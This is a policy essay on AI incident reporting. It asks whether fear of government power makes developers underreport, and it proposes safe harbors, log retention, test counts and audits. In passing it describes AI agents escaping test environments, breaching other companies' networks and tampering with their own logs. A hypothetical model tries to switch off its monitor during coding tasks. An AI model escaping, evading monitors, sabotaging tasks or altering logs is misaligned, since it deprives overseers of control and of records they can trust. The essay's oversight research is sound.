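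Securities law gives Anthropic good reason to be specific. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a false statement or misleading omission in its filing without proving that it meant to deceive them. The 1995 safe harbor for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. Fear of these lawsuits pushes companies to disclose more, as fear of investors' fraud suits did in several of the studies.

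The same law also requires Anthropic to explain what could hurt its shareholders, so the company typically presents a disaster in the filing as something that "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

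In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" because it wants to sound like a normal company. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats controlling its models as a routine problem.

Statements by Anthropic's own staff elsewhere support him to some extent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the whole internet. Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, put the chance that AI kills humans within a decade at more than 10%. These are personal forecasts, and a company's lawyers would be reluctant to put such numbers in a legal document. But an investor who read only the quoted passages of the filing would probably think Anthropic is less worried than Amodei sounds.

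Anthropic also left out how much it spends on safety research, according to Wang and Soni. It had said earlier that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warns in the filing of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety. After the events of February and June, its lawyers would have been careless to omit this risk. The warning shows that the company regards government retaliation as a real risk to its business, but not that it has withheld anything as a result. It also concerns Anthropic's public positions, not its incident reports.

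### Reasons other than fear of the state

Narrow legal thresholds explain most of the missing formal reports. California did not think the law required a report on the Hugging Face breach, and according to Mission Local, the law did not cover the German wiki or the breaches at other developers either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Under these thresholds, a company could comply fully without filing any reports. But they don't explain why OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could investigate, because that work was voluntary from the start.

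Concern for reputation fits the companies' wording better than fear of government leverage does. Anthropic used the phrase "minimal real-world impact" in a public post, and OpenAI also insisted publicly that its agents had not breached any government websites. Customers and journalists read those posts, as well as officials. Concern for reputation can also encourage openness. Some observers praised OpenAI for admitting its part in the attack, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked it for collaborating. Others were less impressed. The campaigner David Krueger said he would celebrate when the company stopped putting his life at risk.

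Competition may explain why the disclosures came close together. The first developer to admit that its models have escaped looks worse than its rivals. Once OpenAI had admitted this, Anthropic and Meta had less to lose, and both followed within weeks. They may also have searched their records after reading about OpenAI's models. Anthropic began its review in the same month.

OpenAI then asked California to toughen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is some evidence against the view that fear of the government makes developers avoid reporting. OpenAI had just disclosed an embarrassing attack and may well have wanted its competitors to have to do the same, and asking for a stricter law is also good publicity. But it would have had little reason to ask for a duty to file more reports if it expected California to use them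 mainly against the companies that file them.

Anthropic's planned share offering gave it another reason to disclose problems. It published the October incidents 17 days before its public filing, and leaving a known problem out of that filing could have led to a lawsuit. This pressure makes a chilling effect harder to detect, because a company that fears the government might still disclose problems if it fears investors more.

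Uncertainty accounts for many of the early mistakes. OpenAI took a week to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own test, and much longer to establish how many agents had taken part. Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for why an investigation that ended in late August left out May, since OpenAI had already acknowledged detecting something in May.

### Looking for direct evidence

The published accounts of the 2026 incidents contain no direct evidence of a chilling effect, such as an email in which a lawyer tells an engineer to delete a sentence because the Commerce Department might read it, or testimony from an employee who was told not to investigate for that reason. Fear of the government could explain several choices they describe, especially the limits on METR and Redwood and the missing report on RubyGems, but each choice also has at least one ordinary explanation.

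Such documents rarely come out within months. DuPont's came out after about twenty years, through a lawsuit, and Meta's came out only because employees handed them over. OpenAI and Anthropic made most of these disclosures less than six months ago, and most of the people who know why the companies chose particular words still work there.

Former employees have begun to talk, but not about whether fear led anyone to hold back a report. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that he had worked there on the risk of models hacking through the systems around them, and that he left partly because the problem was difficult. The state and federal investigators now looking into the Hugging Face breach may be able to demand the internal messages that would show whether anyone held back a report out of fear.

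## What does the evidence imply for AI incident and risk reports?

Until investigators or former employees produce such messages, the behavior of companies and pilots in other fields is the best guide to how AI developers will report. Some of that evidence applies well to AI, especially the findings about repeat measurements, but the findings about anonymity and amnesties apply poorly because there are so few frontier developers and the federal powers they fear most have no fixed limit.

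### How AI compares with the other fields

| Subject of the report | Can officials check it? | Facts or judgments? | Who reports | What the state can do | Would outsiders notice an unreported event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful tax claims | By auditing the company | Judgments | Thousands of companies | Collect the tax, plus penalties set by law | Almost never |
| Factory emissions | Yes, by measuring again | Mostly facts | Thousands of plants | Mostly fines | Sometimes |
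| Drug and device harms | Partly, from patients' records | Mostly facts | Thousands of companies | Restrict or withdraw the product | Often, through doctors and patients |
| Pilots' mistakes | Sometimes, from radar | Mostly facts | A very large number of people | Fine the pilot or suspend a licence | Sometimes |
| Frontier AI incidents and risks | Rarely | Both | A handful of companies | Small state fines, broad federal powers | Mainly when a model reaches someone else's systems |

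The findings from the pollution experiments apply best to tests of models that outsiders can use. An official can pay someone to repeat such a test, just as researchers in Gujarat sent technicians to repeat auditors' readings. A developer that expects this has a reason to get the first result right. Incidents are harder to repeat. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that AI agents combine tools, data and other agents as they work, so the conditions behind an incident may never have occurred in any test. An official then depends on whatever records the developer kept.

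Drug companies, which have little say in what they must report, usually report deaths on time, while DuPont, which could judge the risk for itself, kept quiet about PFOA. AI laws would therefore probably elicit more information by requiring companies to report observable events, such as a model using a password nobody gave it, than by requiring them to report "materially increased" risk. In the United States, there is also a constitutional reason to ask for facts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, notes that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than if it is "highly subjective".

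Anonymity helped NASA win pilots' trust, but it won't help AI companies much. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that readers may be able to identify the developer from the tests a report describes. It proposes hiding the developer's name only from competitors and outside experts, and giving it to trusted government bodies. That protects the developer's reputation but doesn't reduce state leverage. Anonymity could still protect individual employees, although the FAA ran some of its other reporting programmes with unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Because there are so few AI companies, an official can more easily ask each of them the same question and notice who doesn't answer.

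The successful amnesties involved penalties that a government could list in advance, such as the EPA's capped fines for overdue studies, but nobody can write a similar list for export controls.

A more important difference between aviation and AI is the remedy a report leads to. When a pilot reports a confusing instruction from a controller, the remedy is usually a better procedure, and the pilot loses nothing, but when a developer reports that its model keeps escaping from tests, the obvious remedy is to restrict the model. An official who doesn't want to punish the developer may therefore still have to impose the restriction it fears most. Drug regulation is a closer comparison, but a drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a drug, and no American agency has that power over AI developers.

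The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would give the Commerce Department both the reports and the power to act on them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post by an advocate who is sending the sponsors comments, developers would report incidents to a new under secretary within 72 hours, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the secretary would have to make a written finding, orders would lapse after 45 or 90 days without a new finding, and the government would have the burden of proof at a quick hearing. Developers might well find this power less frightening than the one Commerce used in June.

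Pilots also know that radar may have seen them. A reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, which compares AI reporting with aviation, pointed out that air traffic controllers can see what is happening without a report, whereas a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence cannot. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, observes that the public learned of recent incidents only from developers, the companies their agents had broken into, outside researchers and government evaluators. The finding that better detection brings in more reports should therefore hold for agents that reach other people's computers, but we can infer little from it about what happens inside a developer's own network.

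### A breach, a near miss and a risk assessment

If a developer's agents break into another company's network, the victim will have its own logs, so the developer gains little by misstating when the attack began or what the agents took. The developer will probably report those facts promptly and be vague about what only it knows, such as whether its own staff had dismissed an earlier alert. OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face breach fits this pattern. It soon admitted its part but did not let outside investigators examine events in May. Fear of a lawsuit from the victim could explain such vagueness without any fear of the government.

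Suppose an agent escapes a test environment, an engineer stops it before it reaches anyone, and nobody outside the company knows. The greatest danger is that the developer files no report, perhaps because it has classed the escape as a software bug and fixed it. The developer also has a good excuse, because no company can write a careful account of every near miss. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a medical estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. If the developer does file, the report may be fairly frank, since nobody has suffered damage to sue over and stopping the escape makes the company's safeguards look good.

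Assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models are the most vulnerable to defensive wording. California requires regular summaries of these assessments, which makes the subject hard to avoid. But the developer writes the summaries itself, and they cover a model that outsiders usually can't test and a disaster that hasn't happened. If the developer calls the risk "low", an official would struggle to prove otherwise, especially because the law makes an exception for statements made in good faith.

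These assessments also describe what a model can do, which the Commerce Department acted on in June. New York can share the accounts it receives more freely than California can. A developer that has to send both states an account of the same model will probably write one version, with New York's looser sharing rules in mind.

For example, a developer might write, "We assess the risk of sabotage by internally deployed models as low." It could instead write, "In 400 coding tasks, the model tried to switch off its monitor six times, and we noticed four of those attempts only afterwards. Two of our five reviewers would not call the risk low." Both statements could describe the same model. The second gives an official test results and a disagreement among reviewers to ask about, while the first gives her only the conclusion that the risk is low.

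Some assessments will be vague because the company really is uncertain, but it can still report how many tests it ran and any disagreement among its reviewers.

### Who should hear about near misses?

Wei and Heim argue that reporting systems can in principle serve both learning and accountability but rarely do, because the two goals call for opposite designs. An agency that promises never to fine anyone can't hold people to account, but without that promise people won't volunteer their mistakes. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems, with the one for learning run by a body that has no power to punish. One model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes but does not regulate airlines. They add that a regulator may not want reports that make it look bad.

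A neutral recipient is not always enough to get companies to take part. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation reporting system and had NASA run the railway version, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. If most AI developers stayed out of a voluntary system, officials would learn mainly about the most cooperative ones.

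It is also unclear who could fill NASA's role for AI. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed an exchange for AI security findings, but CircleID's article criticises the proposal because the participating organisations would control the exchange and governments would only observe. NIST has the technical expertise, but it is part of the Commerce Department. An independent body would need a secure legal basis. In 2022 the government created a board to investigate major cyberattacks without passing a law to establish it, then dissolved it in January 2025 in the middle of an investigation, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

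The Frontier Model Forum represents Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies that would do much of the reporting. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues for keeping information sharing separate from incident reporting. It describes information sharing as continuous, mutual and dependent on trust, and incident reporting as a formal notice that a company owes an authority after a defined event. If sharing information can trigger a duty to report, the Forum argues, companies "will rationally limit what they share". It therefore thinks that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, and that mandatory reporting should cover precisely defined events, with deadlines that leave time for analysis.

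This agrees with what lawyers say about data breaches, where they withhold information from one agency because it may tell another. It would also spare the Forum's members a duty to report most of their failures. The six companies agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with each other. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no figures. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies' safety practices, says the details of how companies used the agreement are unclear. The agreement covers jailbreaks and restricts what members may do with information they receive from each other. But a month after the Forum published its brief, Amazon told the White House about its own researchers' jailbreak of Anthropic's model.

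People outside the industry have also suggested keeping the reporting of near misses voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and to let them report other incidents voluntarily.

GovAI takes the opposite view and wants laws to require reports of near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use, and independent investigations of the serious ones. It criticises California's narrow threshold, and it criticises European law for not requiring an outside investigation or making developers routinely share what they learn. It also calls for pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports.

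GovAI has the better argument for AI, because outsiders are very unlikely to discover a near miss that a developer keeps to itself. For the same reason, though, a state could seldom catch a developer that ignored a duty to report near misses, so the duty would mostly burden honest companies. GovAI also recommends that laws specify which data developers must preserve. This may matter more, because investigators could examine the data later.

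### What a safe harbor should protect

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, as some environmental and financial rules do. They also suggest sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own. Developers could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith, they suggest.

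Liability protection should help where lawsuits are the main worry. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if a court could not make them hand over the report. Stated intentions are weak evidence, and physicians have little reason to fear export controls. Liability protection may leave those controls untouched, like the federal relief that officials reportedly discussed in November.

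Officials have to act if a report reveals that a model is helping someone build a weapon, so a government can't close this gap by promising to ignore what it reads. But it could promise that developers who report a fault will have a fixed period to repair it before officials restrict the model, unless the danger is imminent. It could also keep the report away from the officials who award contracts. Such a promise would have helped a developer in Anthropic's position in June more than any relief from fines.

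Treating facts and opinions differently, as the bank examination privilege does, would also help. An AI law could require developers to hand over logs and dates, with heavy penalties for hiding them, and prevent plaintiffs and prosecutors from using an engineer's early guess about the cause of an incident. Developers would then have less reason to remove the guess from their reports, and it is often the part other companies can learn from.

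### The case for compulsion

Reporting is mainly meant to prevent harm, and fear can help with that. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of American laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole, so requiring companies to report more seems to have protected people.

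Supporters of compulsory reporting can also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a good deal in 2026 without any safe harbor, so a government that offered one might give up its powers in return for reports it would have received anyway. The reader who commented on CircleID's article thought it would be hard to persuade legislators to grant immunity just after several developers had admitted that their models had escaped. Immunity may also seem unfair, because many people would show some mercy to a pilot who drifts off course by mistake but not to a large company whose agents have broken into somebody's computers.

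*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues on national security grounds that the law should require incident reports once an AI system is in use. It groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research as fields that pose extreme risks.

Mandatory reporting alone has a mixed record. Bommasani and colleagues note that people often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even when they have to, and conclude that reporting systems may work better when everyone wants to solve the problem or when the law offers a safe harbor. A mandatory system also needs investigators. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could comply fully and reveal almost nothing. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the act would require little more in a report than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use,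 and would give the officials who receive it no power to demand documents.

Independent audits could help fill that gap if developers, unlike the plants in Gujarat, do not choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who can read internal messages could check a "low" risk rating against what the staff wrote to each other. After a few such audits, some staff would write less to each other, as happened after the Capital One ruling. A law that requires audits should therefore also specify which records a company must create and keep.

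Kolt and colleagues want both protection for developers that report and sanctions for those that misreport. The two work together, because a developer has the most reason to report a fault when officials would treat a concealed fault much more harshly than a reported one. But officials would have to protect developers that report even when a report is alarming.

### Asking for records instead of prose

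An official can ask a developer to describe what happened, hand over its records, report how many tests it ran, or allow an outside inspection. A description is the easiest of these to make vague, but only a description lets the developer explain why staff closed an alert or what they now think went wrong.

Logs are harder to slant than a company's written account. For security incidents involving agents, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend collecting the messages exchanged, the tools the agent used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and the tasks it passed to other agents. An investigator could use these records to reconstruct an incident without relying on the company's wording. The logs may still contain customers' data or trade secrets, and timestamps from different computers may not match. The agents may also have tampered with the logs, as METR found after the Hugging Face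 breach, so a developer needs to store copies where its models can't reach them.

Developers also need to keep logs long enough for later reviews. European law sets a minimum of six months for high-risk AI systems, which Pustozerova and colleagues think may be too short for an attack that builds gradually. If most of Anthropic's visa applications date from August 2025, a developer that deleted its logs after six months could not have found those applications in a review a year later.

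Logs of one incident don't show how often such incidents happen, so officials also need counts of all the tests. Suppose a model tries to sabotage its task in 10% of runs, and a developer tests it in batches of ten runs. Each batch has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of containing no sabotage attempts. If the developer runs 20 batches, about seven should contain none, and it can publish one of those without altering any results. An official who knew that the model had attempted sabotage in about 20 of 200 runs would see that the published batch was unrepresentative. The FDA achieves something similar by having drug companies register trials in advance.

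Counting failures could discourage testing, a worry that Kolt and colleagues raise about any duty to disclose test results. Officials should therefore consider the failure rate alongside the number and difficulty of the tests, and set a minimum amount of testing. Bommasani and colleagues suggest another incentive to test: excusing developers from some reporting requirements if they test enough before release and publish a summary. But officials might then hear less about what goes wrong after release.

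Outside evaluators can produce evidence that doesn't depend on what the developer reports. Bommasani and colleagues argue that these evaluators are more independent than a company's own staff or contractors, and that thousands of people are willing to do the work. But companies' terms of service often forbid it, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection from bans and lawsuits. This safe harbor would protect evaluators and would not have to reduce developers' own liability.

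Evaluators can do much less about models that a company uses only internally, because they need its permission to see them. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access but limited the questions, and a nervous developer could do the same. So officials should set the scope of an investigation after a serious incident, or at least state publicly what the developer refused to show.

For internal-use assessments, the best request would probably ask the developer for the number of tests, the results and the records of a random sample chosen by someone else, followed by its opinion of the risk. The developer could still word its opinion cautiously, but an official could check whether it matched the results.

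### How to measure a chilling effect

The most direct method is to find incidents independently and check whether developers reported them. Wei and Heim cite an example from aviation, a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems, which received information from many sources besides the main one.

For AI, the independent list could come from companies that agents have broken into, researchers who study public websites, and government evaluators. Researchers could also put decoy servers on the internet and record which agents try to break in. Suppose these sources find 40 reportable incidents in a year, and developers filed reports on 28 of them, a reporting rate of 70%. If developers filed 140 reports in total, a simple estimate of the true number of incidents is 140 divided by 0.7, or 200.

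That estimate holds only if the incidents outsiders found were no more likely to be reported than the rest. In AI they probably were, because a developer has more reason to report an incident that others may have seen. The true reporting rate would then be below 70%, and the true number of incidents above 200. Researchers would also have to withhold their list until the reporting deadline had passed, which they could do for harmless probes of a decoy but not for an attack that was still hurting someone. And they would need to know which developer's agent they had caught, which is one reason GovAI asks for more reliable ways to attribute agents to developers.

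A low reporting rate wouldn't show that developers feared the government. To test for that fear, researchers need to check whether reports change when the government's power does. There are so few developers that comparing companies won't reveal much, but researchers could compare subjects within the same company. Cyber capabilities led to export controls in June 2026, while a model's tendency to make factual mistakes did not. If system cards began describing the same cyber test scores more vaguely after June but stayed just as plain about factual mistakes, fear of the state would be a good explanation. Developers also have security reasons to say less about cyberattacks, so researchers should look for missing failure rates and risk ratings and ignore missing technical instructions. Zou made a similar comparison using pollutants that had no legal limit.

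Researchers could also compare how a developer describes the same incident to different readers. They could count the dates, earlier warnings and admissions of uncertainty in a report to a state that may forward it to Washington, then do the same for the developer's account to an evaluator with no power over the company. The totals California publishes aren't detailed enough for this, so the state would have to give a few researchers confidential access to the filings.

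The safe harbor pilots that GovAI wants would be the best opportunity to test whether fear of punishment suppresses reports, if governments design them as experiments. There are too few companies to divide into two groups, so a government could instead list a dozen kinds of near miss and choose six at random for protection in the first year. If developers reported a larger share of independently found incidents in the protected categories than in the others, and described them more fully, that would suggest fear had been suppressing reports. If protection made no difference, the promise might have been too weak to trust, so researchers should also ask employees, in confidence, whether they had left anything out and whom they were worried about.
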